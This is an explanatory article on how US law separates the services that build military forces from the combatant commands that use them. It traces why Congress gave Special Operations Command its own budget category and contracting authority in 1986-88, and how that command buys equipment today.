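# Special Operations Command and Cyber Command: US military commands that both build and use their forces

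## What does it mean to separate building forces from using them?

United States law divides military work between organisations that build forces and those that use them. The services, such as the Army and the Navy, are force providers. They recruit people, train them and buy their equipment. Combatant commands, such as Central Command in the Middle East, are force employers, which conduct operations with the resulting units. The division took its present form in the Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986, and most of the armed forces still work under it. Special Operations Command and Cyber Command are partial exceptions because they conduct operations and also hold some of a service's powers.

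### Services, departments and commands

The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, contains five services: the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. They belong to three military departments, each under a civilian secretary. The Marine Corps is part of the Department of the Navy, and the Space Force is part of the Department of the Air Force (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A power that a law gives to one of these secretaries therefore belongs to a civilian, and the uniformed heads of the department's services work for that civilian.

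The usual kind of combatant command is a unified command, which the United States Code defines in *Combatant Commands* (2024) as one with "broad, continuing missions" and forces from two or more military departments. Some combatant commands, such as Indo-Pacific Command, cover a region, and others cover a function, such as operations in space. A four-star general or admiral leads each one.

Separating building forces from using them produces two chains of command, both starting with the President and the Secretary of Defense. The operational chain, used for missions, runs from them to the combatant commander. The administrative chain, used for organising, training, equipping and funding forces, runs to the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command and control, servicemembers belong permanently to their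 military department, whichever command uses them. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, may pass orders along the operational chain but commands no forces.

### The 1986 act

Before 1986 the two chains were not clearly separated. After the Second World War, President Truman and others wanted the services to work more closely together, while critics feared that a fully integrated military would grow too powerful for civilians to control. The compromise was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a committee of the service chiefs with no power of command. But the chiefs kept executive and administrative duties for the combatant commands, which let them influence operations already under way. The Congressional Research Service connects the 1986 reform to operational failures in the early 1980s, including the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran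 in 1980 and the deployment of Marines to Beirut in 1983. Some observers blamed the failures on confusion over whether the services or the combatant commanders were in charge.

The Senate passed its version of the reform by 95 votes to 0, and the House passed its own by 406 to 4. Negotiators from both chambers then settled the differences and explained their choices in a conference report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Goldwater-Nichols Department of Defense Reorganization Act of 1986* (1986). The division of labour already existed, since the services had always raised the forces. The negotiators mostly strengthened the commanders who used them. They decided that neither of the military's existing terms, "command" and "full operational command", accurately described the authority a combatant commander needed, so they wrote out a list of functions instead. The list includes directing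 all aspects of operations, joint training and logistics, and organising and employing forces as the commander thinks necessary for the mission.

The negotiators also gave combatant commanders a veto over who serves directly under them, so that those subordinates would see the commander, rather than officers in their own service, as their superior. The military departments continued to build forces but were instructed to meet the commands' operational requirements.

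### One brigade and four powers

One example is an Army brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, in the 4th Infantry Division. *Army Stands Up Western Hemisphere Command in Major Force Restructure*, from the military officers' association MOAA, reports that a reorganisation begun in December 2025 moved the division under I Corps, a headquarters that now answers to U.S. Army Pacific. Four powers determine what such a brigade is and does: supplying its people, controlling its money, buying its equipment and commanding its missions.

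The brigade's soldiers come from the Army, which also pays and promotes them. The United States Code makes the Secretary of the Army responsible for recruiting, organising and training, under the direction of the Secretary of Defense. The Army's institutional force does much of this work. It recruits, schools and mobilises soldiers and does not normally deploy. One of its headquarters, Transformation and Training Command, designs and trains Army forces. The brigade belongs to the operational force, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the Army puts at about two-thirds of the Regular Army. A combatant commander has limited influence over personnel, and can suspend an officer from duty, for instance, but only recommend a reassignment.

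Money follows the same route. The Army draws up a budget under guidance from the Secretary of Defense, Congress appropriates the funds, and the Army spends them on the brigade's pay, training and upkeep. Even money for operations typically passes through the military department to the Army headquarters within the combatant command. The Congressional Research Service found no publicly accessible way for Congress to track directly how much goes to each command. Combatant commands also have small budgets of their own. The law provides for separate budget proposals, which may cover joint exercises, training, contingencies and selected operations, and the Chairman can give commanders extra money from an initiative fund. No more than $25 million a year from that fund may go to items that cost over $300,000 each, which is too little to equip a brigade.

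The power to buy equipment is separate from control of the money. It includes deciding what to develop, signing the contracts and managing the programmes. Within the Army's headquarters, the United States Code gives sole responsibility for acquisition to the civilian secretary's office, so the Chief of Staff's uniformed staff cannot run its own acquisition office. The commander in the Pacific may know best what the brigade lacks, but can only state a requirement. The Chairman collects these requirements from all the commands, advises the Secretary of Defense on their priority and on how well the services' budgets match them, and can propose an alternative budget. The Secretary of Defense then decides what to ask Congress for.

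When the Secretary of Defense directs the Army to assign a brigade to Indo-Pacific Command, command of the brigade's missions passes to the combatant commander. The commander can then organise and employ it as the mission requires, working through U.S. Army Pacific, the Army's component of that command. The Army still has to administer and support the brigade, but its Chief of Staff has no operational authority over it once it deploys. Only the Secretary can authorise its transfer to another command. Shorter loans between commands also need the Secretary's signature, and such orders can come many times a day, according to *When the world's at stake* in War on the Rocks.

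The line between building and using forces is less sharp than this account suggests. A combatant commander trains units from different services to fight together, and may coordinate and approve the parts of administration that a mission requires, including "control of resources and equipment". The Secretary of Defense may also move the job of supporting assigned forces from a military department to another body, including a combatant command. The U.S. House of Representatives report urged commanders to identify support functions that their own commands should perform.

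Some headquarters both build forces and use them. In December 2025 the U.S. Army announced the merger of three of its commands into one that serves Northern Command and Southern Command (*US Army activates Western Hemisphere Command in historic transition ceremony*, 2025). The new command is also to hold forces in the United States that remain under the Army secretary's control.

### Reasons for the division

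Separating the two jobs protects long-term preparation from immediate demands. A combatant commander is responsible for what happens in the region this year, while a new armoured vehicle may take a decade to develop. If one officer controlled both the operation and the vehicle's budget, that officer would be tempted to take money from the vehicle whenever the operation ran short. The Secretary of the Army doesn't run operations and so has less reason to divert the money.

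This separation also keeps any single commander from controlling every step. An officer who wants to expand an operation needs people, equipment and funds that other officials supply, and each of those officials has a chance to object.

The conference report lists eight aims for the act, and neither advantage is among them. Congress wanted to strengthen civilian authority in the department, improve military advice, and give combatant commanders clear responsibility and the authority to match. It also wanted more attention to strategy and contingency planning, more efficient use of resources, better management of officers in joint posts, and more effective operations and administration. Most of these aims concern helping the services fight well together and making clear who is responsible for the result. The arguments about long-term preparation and divided control are later interpretations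 of what the structure achieves.

The report does contain similar versions of both arguments. It kept the Chairman out of the chain of command to preserve civilian control, out of concern about concentrating military power in that office. It also warned that buying weapons would distract the Chairman from planning and operations, where it called the Chairman's role "far too important" for that. The modern argument also holds that one job would crowd out another, but in the opposite direction.

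The division is in tension with one of the 1986 act's stated aims, that a commander's authority should match the commander's responsibility, because others control much of what decides whether a mission succeeds. *Advantages of Assigned Forces* (Reed, 2016) cited this aim in arguing that the Pentagon should assign more forces to the combatant commands. In December 2016, Congress instead loosened the rule on assigning forces. The 1986 act had required the departments to assign all their forces to the commands, except those that carried out the departments' own functions. The amended law requires them to assign only the forces that the Secretary of Defense specifies, and the rest stay with their department.

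Separating the building of forces from their use seems to protect preparation only partly. The Pentagon makes a yearly plan for distributing forces around the world, but regional commanders may ask for more than the plan gives them, and they often do. Federal News Network reported on a letter in which House members of both parties told Lloyd Austin, then Secretary of Defense, that these extra requests had become routine and were hurting readiness by stretching the forces too thin. A separate budget can protect the development of a future vehicle, but it does much less to protect a brigade's training schedule when three regions want the brigade at once.

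### The cost to the user

The drawback of this division is that the commander who uses the forces depends on the priorities of the service that builds them. A service has to support several commands at once and prepare for wars that may be twenty years off, so it weighs any one commander's needs against many others. A need that much of the service shares, such as a new rifle, has many supporters, but a need specific to one small group of users has few and can go unmet every year without anyone having decided that it was unimportant.

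The Army Transformation Initiative, which began in 2025, raises the problem on a larger scale. It changes the Army's units and headquarters and cancels or alters some weapons purchases. *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organization* (Feickert and M'Bai, 2026) identifies the Army's ability to meet the combatant commands' requirements as a possible issue for Congress, but it does not report a shortfall. The risk arises because the Army redesigns itself and the commands have to work with the forces that result.

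A commander who loses out can appeal. By law, commanders must promptly inform the Secretary of Defense if their authority is too weak to command effectively, and the Chairman serves as their spokesman on requirements. Both routes end with the Secretary, who must weigh the request against everyone else's. The War on the Rocks commentary finds a similar weakness in how the Pentagon shares out forces, where each decision to move a unit may be reasonable but together the decisions can fail to support a coherent strategy.

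Another approach is to give the commands that use forces some of the powers of the services that build them. Congress tried this on a modest scale in 2003, when it gave acquisition authority to Joint Forces Command, which was then responsible for joint experiments. President Obama approved that command's closure in 2011, and Congress repealed the provision in 2018. Two larger grants of power remain in force and have created what one can call hybrid commands. Special Operations Command, which Congress wrote into law within weeks of the Goldwater-Nichols Act, prepares special operations forces for missions and has its own budget and authority to buy the equipment peculiar to them. Cyber Command, which Congress put on a similar legal footing in 2016, directs military operations in cyberspace and has gained control over planning and spending for the teams that carry them out. Each holds only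 part of a service's powers, because the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force still recruit, pay and promote the people in both.

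## Why did Congress make an exception for special operations forces?

Congress made an exception for special operations forces because a small, influential group of its members came to believe that the military services would keep spending special operations money on other things, whatever Congress told them. Special operations forces are small units trained for work such as hostage rescue, raids behind enemy lines and advising foreign troops. In the early 1980s the Army had the Special Forces, or Green Berets, and the Rangers. The Navy had the SEALs, and the Air Force had crews who flew these units into hostile territory. Each service built its own units and also had tanks, ships or fighters to pay for.

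*Special Operations and Low-Intensity Conflict Legislation* (Boykin, 1991) gives the fullest account of how they reached that view. Boykin, an Army colonel at the Army War College, interviewed people who had drafted the law, lobbied for it or carried it out. He did not interview the law's two main opponents in the Pentagon, Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Richard Armitage, an Assistant Secretary of Defense. His account is largely the reformers' version of events, though earlier studies agree with much of it.

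### Iran and Grenada

The services cut special operations forces heavily after the Vietnam War. The Army went from seven active Special Forces groups to three, and funding for special operations fell by 95 per cent during the 1970s, according to a Congressional Research Service report that Boykin cites. Defense Media Network's *SOCOM at 25*, which draws on Senator William Cohen's recollections, describes how the Air Force tried to end a special operations helicopter programme and the Navy tried to move the SEALs into the reserves.

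In April 1980 President Carter sent a force to rescue 53 American hostages in Iran. The force got only as far as a landing site in the desert, where the commander on the ground recommended calling off the mission. A helicopter and a transport aircraft then collided, killing eight men. Koren's 1988 article *Congress Wades into Special Operations* points out that no organisation had existed to plan, train for and carry out such a mission. Officers had to assemble units from separate services, and the preparations took six months.

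An official panel recommended a permanent joint task force for counterterrorism, and the Pentagon set one up that autumn. General Edward Meyer, the Army's Chief of Staff, went further and proposed a unified command for this kind of warfare. By most accounts, the Air Force and Navy blocked the idea.

The invasion of Grenada, a small Caribbean island, followed in October 1983. Koren reports that planners first saw it as a special operations mission. As conventional Army and Marine units joined, the planners apparently gave up some of what the special units did best, such as operating at night. The SEALs and Delta Force, the Army's counterterrorism unit, both took casualties.

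The operations in Iran and Grenada raised questions about who should command special operations forces. Congress also gave a commander a budget and the power to buy equipment because of a separate series of disputes over money.

### Money for a radio and an aircraft

Noel Koch, then the Pentagon official responsible for special operations, said in a 1985 interview that each service paid for its traditional core first and everything else competed for what was left. No service had ever counted special operations as part of its core.

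Boykin gives an example from 1982. The Army had worked for years on a long-range radio system for the Special Forces, but a lack of funds kept delaying it. Meyer, worried by growing criticism that the Pentagon neglected these forces, agreed to commit $5 million if Koch would find the same amount elsewhere. Both produced the money. Less than ten days later, a member of the Army staff called Koch to say that the Army had moved its share to another purpose. Meyer apparently knew nothing about it. Koch wrote to the office of the Secretary of the Army, which promptly returned the money to the radio project.

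The project therefore lost little. But Meyer was the service chief most sympathetic to special operations, and his own staff had reversed his decision within days. A less sympathetic chief, or an official less persistent than Koch, might not have got the money back.

The dispute over the MC-130 Combat Talon lasted much longer. The Talon is a long-range aircraft for delivering troops into hostile territory. According to Koch, the war plans required five times as many as the Air Force had. Congress repeatedly authorised money for more, but Boykin writes that the Air Force moved the money elsewhere every year and never bought the aircraft.

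Sloan (1989), an Army lieutenant colonel, described the same history as a series of postponements in *Should the Commander in Chief, United States Special Operations Command Have the Authority...*, a study of whether the new command should buy its own equipment. The Air Force established in 1979 that it needed a new model, the Combat Talon II, but kept pushing the purchase into the next year's budget. Each year the plane ranked somewhere between 51st and 65th on the procurement list of the Military Airlift Command, which ran the Air Force's transport aircraft.

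Senator Sam Nunn told the Senate in August 1986 that he and Senator Barry Goldwater had written letters, and that Congress had then ordered the Pentagon to include transport aircraft for special operations forces in its five-year spending plan. Congress held up other aircraft programmes until the Pentagon complied, but the Pentagon later took the transport aircraft out of the plan. Nunn said this had happened "over and over again".

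The shortage hampered the US response when hijackers seized the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in October 1985. The aircraft carrying a SEAL rescue team from the United States reportedly broke down several times. By the time the team arrived, the hijackers had killed one American hostage and released the others.

Some evidence also supports the Pentagon. Funding for special operations rose from $441 million in fiscal year 1981 to a requested $1.6 billion for fiscal 1987. The Army created its first special operations aviation units, and the Air Force improved its aircraft but did not add more. Sloan concluded that the facts did not fully justify Congress's displeasure, and noted that Congress had never specified what kind of force it wanted.

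These figures make it hard to argue that the Pentagon was simply running special operations down. But the growth started from a very low base after the cuts of the 1970s, and Koren found that much of the new money supported plans for a conventional war. Larger totals also did not protect particular items, since the Army diverted the radio money and the Air Force deferred the Talon during the years of growth.

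### Three plans for a new organisation

Cohen, a Republican from Maine, and Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, led the campaign for reform in the Senate. Dan Daniel, a Virginia Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on military readiness, led it in the House. Daniel had little background in special operations and relied on people who had more, above all Samuel Wilson, a retired general who had sat on the panel that studied the Iran mission.

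In August 1985 a military magazine published an article under Daniel's name proposing that special operations become a "sixth service", with the Coast Guard counted as the fifth. Daniel had not written it. According to Boykin, it was the work of Ted Lunger, a House staff member and former Special Forces officer, and Lynn Rylander, Koch's deputy at the Pentagon. They wrote six articles, three calling for radical change and three defending existing arrangements, and then looked for prominent people to sign them. Koch signed one of the articles against a sixth service. Daniel wanted a controversy big enough for Congress to notice, so the articles are poor evidence of what the people who signed them thought.

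By the summer of 1986 Congress had three serious plans to consider. Daniel's bill dropped the idea of a service and proposed a National Special Operations Agency. A civilian director would run the agency and report straight to the Secretary of Defense, and a general or admiral under the director would command the forces. Lunger explained that the main purpose was to keep the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the special operations budget. The House group doubted that the existing system would reform itself and wanted to take special operations out of it.

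The Senate bill, which Cohen introduced in May, kept these forces within the military command structure. It called for a unified combatant command under a four-star officer, with a new Assistant Secretary of Defense to supervise it. It also proposed a board in the White House's National Security Council to coordinate policy on "low-intensity conflict", a term then used for terrorism, insurgency and other violence short of conventional war.

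Crowe presented the Pentagon's alternative in July and August. The Pentagon would set up a Special Operations Force Command by its own decision, within about six months, and a three-star officer would lead it. The plan included no new assistant secretary or White House board. The commander's rank mattered because four-star officers led the services and the other combatant commands, so a three-star commander would have been junior to everyone the command had to compete with for money. Boykin reports that Crowe offered the fourth star at the last moment.

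Armitage objected that Daniel's agency would "bifurcate the lines of command and control", because a civilian agency would direct forces in parallel with the military commanders. Nunn had a similar worry. The Goldwater-Nichols Act, then nearing completion, was meant to strengthen the combatant commanders, and a separate agency would have worked against that aim.

### From a resolution to a binding law

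Until August 1986, Cohen had not decided to order the Pentagon to act. According to James Locher, the Senate staff member who drafted much of the legislation, Cohen told colleagues on the morning of 5 August that the proposal would go forward as a "Sense of the Senate". This is a formal statement of opinion, which the Pentagon could have ignored.

Later that day Richard Scholtes testified to a Senate subcommittee. Scholtes had retired as a major general less than a month earlier, and had led the Joint Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the most sensitive missions, during the invasion of Grenada. He gave most of his testimony in closed session. He argued that conventional commanders had misunderstood the special units and used them in ways that wasted their advantages and led to deaths. Cohen then took Scholtes to see senators who had missed the hearing. The next day Cohen introduced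 the measure as binding legislation, and 26 senators eventually joined as cosponsors.

Cohen credited Scholtes with the change of mind, and the timing is consistent with that. But Wilson, who had believed for years that pressure from Congress would be enough, had also testified that only binding legislation would work. Koren holds the Pentagon partly responsible because it made no serious proposal until the summer of 1986. He thinks Congress might have settled for a resolution if the Pentagon had acted sooner.

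Scholtes's evidence was about how special operations forces were used. It strengthened the case for a separate command, but had much less to do with who should buy the command's equipment.

Negotiators from the two chambers met in September to combine their bills. The Senate side argued that Daniel's agency contradicted the Goldwater-Nichols Act, and Wilson, by then a consultant to Daniel, quickly accepted the point. The House gave up the agency but insisted on a separate category for special operations in the Pentagon's long-term spending plan, which sorts all defense spending into "major force programs". It became Major Force Program 11, or MFP-11. Armitage had told the Senate in August that the Pentagon was already taking steps to create such a category, but Lunger wanted the law to require it. Daniel called the result a "CINC with a checkbook", using the abbreviation for commander in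 chief, the title that combatant commanders then held.

The negotiators admitted that the law was unusually detailed, but explained that the problems were serious and that the Pentagon had shown itself unable or unwilling to solve them. On 1 October John Poindexter, President Reagan's National Security Advisor, warned the sponsors that such detailed instructions might unconstitutionally limit the President's authority as commander in chief. Congress replied that it had created the system of unified commands by law and could refine it by law, and the administration dropped the matter.

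### One law, then two more

The law, known as the Nunn-Cohen or Cohen-Nunn amendment, dates from the autumn of 1986. Writers often misdate it to 1987, as Defense Media Network's *From World War II to Nunn-Cohen* does, probably because it was part of the defense legislation for fiscal year 1987 and the command opened in that calendar year.

The law requiring a special operations command was enacted on 18 October 1986, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for special operations forces*. The Goldwater-Nichols Act, enacted 17 days earlier, had only told the Pentagon to study such a command. The new section first became law in a spending act, and Congress enacted an identical section on 14 November in the annual defense authorization act, which most histories cite. The Pentagon had 180 days from October's enactment, until 16 April 1987, to put the section into effect.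 It activated Special Operations Command that day, according to the command's official history, USSOCOM (2007). President Reagan had approved the command three days earlier.

The command began with fewer powers than it has now. The 1986 law made the commander responsible for developing and acquiring "special operations-peculiar" equipment, which broadly means equipment that only these forces need. But it did not give the commander legal authority to contract, and procurement rules meant that the commander could obtain little without heavy involvement from other parts of the Pentagon. The law also put the new Assistant Secretary in charge of preparing budget proposals and gave the commander only a duty to advise and assist.

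A year later, in a conference report of November 1987, Congress complained of "insufficient progress" and was particularly concerned about equipment purchasing. Some in Congress spoke of "malicious implementation". The Pentagon had been slow to fill the Assistant Secretary's post, and the Navy had resisted handing over the SEALs, arguing that they belonged to its Atlantic and Pacific fleets. Caspar Weinberger, the Secretary of Defense, ruled against the Navy in October 1987.

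On 4 December 1987 Congress gave the commander the authority of a "head of agency" to make purchases and sign contracts. In the services, civilian secretaries hold this power, so giving it to a general was unusual. The same amendment required the commander to have an inspector general who would audit the command's purchases and contracts.

The remaining issue was the budget. Each service writes a Program Objective Memorandum, which sets out its planned spending over several years, and the Pentagon builds its overall plan from these memoranda. Some officials, not all of them opponents of the law, argued that Special Operations Command should not write one. John Russ, who handled MFP-11 in the new Assistant Secretary's office, thought that the law did not require a separate memorandum and that writing one was probably not in the command's interest. Boykin accepts that parts of the law were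 ambiguous, so not all of the delay was obstruction.

Congress ended the argument with an amendment of 29 September 1988. It made the commander responsible for preparing budget proposals, sending them to the Secretary of Defense, and controlling how the command's forces spent their funds. Nunn told the Senate that the commander was to have "sole responsibility" for the memorandum. William Taft, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, assigned the budget duties to the command in January 1989. The command took control of some programmes in October 1990 and of the whole of MFP-11 in October 1991, five years after the original law.

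*Providing Resources for Special Operations Forces* (Giles, Altizer and Parker, 1989), a study under contract to the Pentagon, estimated that the money that came with the power would fall $1.3 billion short through fiscal 1997. The services had usually dealt with special operations problems by finding money for the next year or two, and had put little into the later years of their plans, so the plans they transferred to MFP-11 were already underfunded.

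The services also disagreed about what to transfer. The Army included ammunition, while the Navy and Air Force did not. The Navy's Pacific Fleet transferred a tenth as much for boat maintenance as the Atlantic Fleet, although their boats and workloads were nearly identical. The Pentagon corrected the maintenance figure in December 1988. Giles and colleagues relied on interviews and had no access to the Pentagon's budget data, so their total is approximate.

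Even with a full budget, the command would have depended on the services, which still recruited its people and provided much of their basic training, medical care and bases. The command had to negotiate agreements for this support, and Giles and colleagues expected as many as 100 issues with each military department. GAO's *Special Operations Command* (1990), a review by Congress's auditors, found the work incomplete and recommended that the Secretary of Defense set deadlines. By June 1992 the auditors judged that the Pentagon had met the intent of the recommendation.

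### The argument over buying power

Sloan's 1989 study rejected the case against giving the commander buying power, but first set it out in detail. Opponents could accept a unified command, a civilian advocate and a separate budget program (MFP-11), but they thought that also letting the commander develop and buy equipment was unnecessary and likely to do harm. The Goldwater-Nichols Act had just given all combatant commanders a greater say in the budget, and even Meyer had testified that he was confident in the new command if MFP-11 had proper support.

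One expected harm was duplication, because the services already had large organisations for developing and buying equipment and the command would have to hire people to do similar work. Crowe told the Senate that no structure could cut special operations forces off from the services' support "without becoming prohibitively expensive". Another expected harm was that procurement would distract the commander from warfighting. Preparing forces for use anywhere in the world was already a large enough job, and the regional commanders left procurement to the services and defense agencies.

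Opponents also feared that special privileges would isolate these forces from the rest of the military. Armitage said a solution imposed from outside would "reinforce the subliminal wall" between them. At the ceremony for the new command in June 1987, Crowe told its first commander, General James Lindsay, to break that wall down. According to Defense Media Network, Cohen remembered the services complaining about the creation of "a whole new service". Cohen answered that the aim was to unify forces the services already had.

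The argument for the exception is that influencing a budget is different from controlling it, a distinction Sloan took from an earlier report by Giles and others. Combatant commanders could press their priorities, but the services still wrote their own budgets, and a small force could make its case well every year and still rank 51st on the list. Crowe conceded much of this, testifying that "small forces invariably have difficulty competing against larger forces for budget dollars" and that the problem would grow.

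Sloan also answered the objections about duplication and distraction. The command planned to use the services' buying systems where possible and to handle only what they could not do well, such as getting small numbers of unusual items quickly. Some tasks would overlap, but nobody would buy the same item twice. Buying equipment would not distract the commander because it was a large part of his main job. The law made preparing forces the command's principal function and normally left missions to the regional commanders. Sloan also saw an advantage in having one person weigh an Army radio against a Navy boat, since each service had previously drawn up its own special operations budget with little regard for the others.

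Sloan concluded that Congress had put the authority in the right place. Part of the reasoning is circular, because Sloan treats the law's description of the command as proof that the job suits a combatant commander. The conclusion was also a prediction, since in April 1989 the command did not yet control its own budget and had little track record in purchasing.

But the evidence at the time supported the reformers on the main point. Congress had used most of its forms of influence, from sending letters to blocking other aircraft, and the Air Force still put off the Talon. The radio episode showed the same weakness inside the Army. The Pentagon could point to a rising total, but it had no good explanation for why money set aside for special operations kept going elsewhere.

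The evidence that the command needed control of its money is stronger than the evidence that it needed the power to sign contracts. In both cases the problem was that a service moved funds, and a protected budget addresses that directly. Nobody tried the arrangement opponents preferred, in which the command would have had its own budget and the services would have done all the buying. The slow progress of 1987 suggests that responsibility for equipment meant little without the authority to contract. But the commander also lacked control of the budget that year, so it is hard to tell which problem did more damage.

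Some of the opponents' warnings also proved partly right. Boykin found in 1991 that the reforms had produced at least five new headquarters, and that many people thought the command's budget staff too small and inexperienced. Special operations forces also became more isolated financially. Before the change, a project that ran short could often use money that another programme had failed to spend, and Navy special warfare units regularly drew on the surface fleets in this way. Once special operations had a separate budget, such help became rare.

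The Talon was slow to benefit. In April 1991 Boykin reported that the existing aircraft had been modified but none had been added to the force. USSOCOM's later history lists the Combat Talon II among the equipment used in the Gulf War early that year, so the first of them may have been arriving as Boykin wrote, about twelve years after the Air Force established the need for them.

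## What may Special Operations Command build and buy, and how well has it done so?

Special Operations Command (SOCOM) may develop and buy equipment specific to special operations, prepare its own budget and train the forces assigned to it. Its record as a buyer is mixed. In 2026 Congress's auditors examined nine of its most expensive or most closely watched programmes. Eight had kept to their cost goals, but five were late, one by almost five years.

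### From a need to a contract

Section 167 of title 10 of the U.S. Code sets out the command's powers, and the main ones match the steps by which a military organisation gets new equipment. The first step is establishing a need. SOCOM's commander validates requirements for special operations, which means officially accepting that the needs are real, and then ranks them by priority.

Since 1988, the commander of Special Operations Command has prepared the command's budget proposal and controlled how its forces spend the funds. The proposal may include money for developing and buying equipment.

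SOCOM's commander controls spending on special equipment even for special operations units that work for other combatant commands, such as those whose missions are directed by a regional commander in Europe or the Pacific. The Secretary of Defense decides how much control SOCOM has over these units' other spending.

Reserve units have a separate rule because their pay comes from the military departments' budgets. SOCOM's commander must consult the departments' secretaries before proposing how much to spend on these units. The secretaries must consult the commander about the units' share of the personnel budget. If they disagree, the Secretary of Defense receives both opinions.

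The last step is the contract, which the commander can sign as a "head of agency". GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) explains that a head of agency can delegate most of the buying powers that come with that status. According to *Acquisition Authority*, a statement on SOCOM's website, the commander has delegated them to an acquisition executive, who runs the command's buying organisation.

Congress wrote the acquisition executive's job into law in 2008. The executive negotiates agreements under which a service buys equipment for the command, and supervises the purchase even when the service's staff carry it out. If a service is developing something that SOCOM also plans to use, the executive represents the command as a customer. In 2013 Congress added a duty to deliver equipment rapidly. It also placed the executive under the Pentagon's senior acquisition official, subject to the same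 oversight as the services' acquisition executives.

The commander's other duties in building forces mostly concern training. SOCOM trains its assigned forces, runs specialised courses for officers and noncommissioned officers, and develops doctrine and tactics. The commander must ensure that these forces are ready for combat and monitor the readiness of special operations units in other commands. Since 2016 the commander has carried out many of these duties under the authority of the Assistant Secretary of Defense for special operations.

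### What the services keep

SOCOM's buying powers cover only "special operations-peculiar" items. The Congressional Research Service's *United States Special Operations Command Acquisition Authorities* (2018) quotes the Pentagon directive that defines the term. An item qualifies if special operations missions require it and no service has a common requirement for it. Modifications to standard equipment and items that a mission needs urgently also qualify if the commander approves them, which gives the commander some say over what SOCOM can buy.

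Equipment stops being special operations-peculiar once a service adopts it for general use. Defense Media Network gives the example of a rail that SOCOM added to its M4 carbines (short rifles) for attaching sights and lights. Conventional forces adopted the rail too. Under the directive, such an item becomes common equipment, which the services must pay for. The Army already supplies special operations forces with ammunition for the M4. A military department also has to buy any weapon SOCOM wants that is not peculiar to special operations.

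The services have more control over special operations personnel, including their pay and promotion, than over equipment. SOCOM's commander monitors promotions and coordinates with the military departments on assignments, retention, education and special pay. Until 2016 the commander could only monitor these matters, and only for officers. In December 2022 Congress ordered the military departments, the Assistant Secretary and the commander to review how they divide this work, including whether special operations personnel had enough opportunities for promotion.

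SOCOM also relies on the services' buying organisations, as Sloan expected in 1989. It has a general agreement with each of the four services that supply its forces. An agreement for each programme then sets out who does what. Some programme staff work at SOCOM's headquarters in Tampa, Florida. Others work inside service organisations such as the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center, but they spend SOCOM's money and follow its policies.

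### The budget

MFP-11, the protected budget category that dates from the 1986 law, pays for developing, buying and maintaining special operations-peculiar equipment. The Pentagon asked Congress for $18.4 billion for SOCOM for fiscal year 2027, according to an Inside Defense report cited by The Daily Wire. The MFP-11 total may differ somewhat, because this figure is for the command rather than the budget category. The figure also understates what special operations forces cost the country, because the services' own budgets cover these forces' pay and common equipment.

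The request is 1.2 per cent of a proposed defense budget of $1.5 trillion, down from 2 per cent in 2019. The smaller share does not necessarily mean the command is shrinking, because the $1.5 trillion is the largest defense request on record. *Special Operations Budget Increase Request Follows Successes*, from the advocacy group SOAA, reports that supporters of special operations want a much larger budget of at least $24 billion by fiscal year 2031.

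About a quarter of the $18.4 billion would be spent on developing and buying equipment. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit P-1* (2026) lists $2.80 billion for SOCOM's purchases, up from $2.50 billion in 2026. The department's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists about $1.62 billion for special operations research and development, slightly less than the year before. The largest purchasing line is $511 million for "Warrior Systems", which covers items that cost less than $5 million.

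Separately, the 2027 request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a drone office under SOCOM, SOFX reported. The office received $225.9 million in 2026. Only $1 billion of the new request was in regular discretionary spending, and the rest depended on Congress passing a separate budget bill.

### Building a gunship

The Air Force and SOCOM split the cost of the AC-130J gunship, for example, which is a transport aircraft converted to attack targets on the ground, often close to friendly troops. The Air Force develops and buys the basic C-130 transport, which it also needs for ordinary units. SOCOM pays for the additions that only special operations forces need, including navigation equipment and weapons.

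The most important addition is the Precision Strike Package, which equips the AC-130J gunship to support ground troops and carry out armed reconnaissance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lieutenant General Donald Wurster of Air Force Special Operations Command described an early plan for 16 AC-130Js. The plan was to expand an existing weapons package from the MC-130W, another special operations version of the C-130, for the new gunship.

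In fiscal year 2026 SOCOM's purchasing budget included $58.2 million for the Precision Strike Package. It also included $243.4 million for a budget line that covers both the AC-130J and the MC-130J, which carries troops into and out of hostile territory. The Department of War does not divide that amount between the two aircraft, and neither figure includes the Air Force's spending on basic transports.

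The AC-130J has been one of the command's more successful programmes. GAO found that it reached full operational capability 13 months ahead of its goal and stayed within its cost limit. Users had their own test aircraft. When they found that a planned threat warning system did not meet their requirements, the programme dropped it for the time being and kept modifying aircraft while looking for an alternative. Officials also credited close communication between the organisations involved, which matters when one supplies the aircraft and another the weapons.

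This division leaves a gap in the protection MFP-11 gives. The dispute over the Combat Talon in the 1980s was about an aircraft the Air Force kept failing to buy. SOCOM now has its own money to modify aircraft, but it still depends on the Air Force to provide them.

### Whether special powers bring speed

SOCOM has a reputation for buying things faster than the services do, and some observers attribute this to its legal powers. On its website, the command also credits its "distinct authorities" for letting it work "in a streamlined fashion". James Geurts, a former acquisition executive, reportedly claimed in 2014 that special operations purchases took a tenth of the time and money, with a twentieth of the people.

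In 2018 the Congressional Research Service compared SOCOM's powers with those of the military departments and found no exemptions or waivers that would explain such a difference. The command follows the same federal procurement rules and Pentagon instructions as everyone else, and has to produce the same documents. James Smith, then the acquisition executive, stressed this because he feared that other organisations would refuse to learn from SOCOM if they believed it followed different rules.

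In some ways SOCOM has fewer powers than the services. Congress often grants new buying powers to "the military departments", a term that legally excludes SOCOM. For example, the defense law for fiscal year 2017 let the departments' secretaries transfer money to promising prototypes so they could enter production sooner. To get such a power, SOCOM has to go through the Secretary of Defense or ask Congress to change the law.

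SOCOM's legal authority is still valuable because it lets the command decide to buy a special radio and sign the contract without first persuading a service to budget for it. In the 1980s, getting a service to agree could delay a purchase for years. But the authority does not shorten the reviews or testing that a programme must go through once it has begun.

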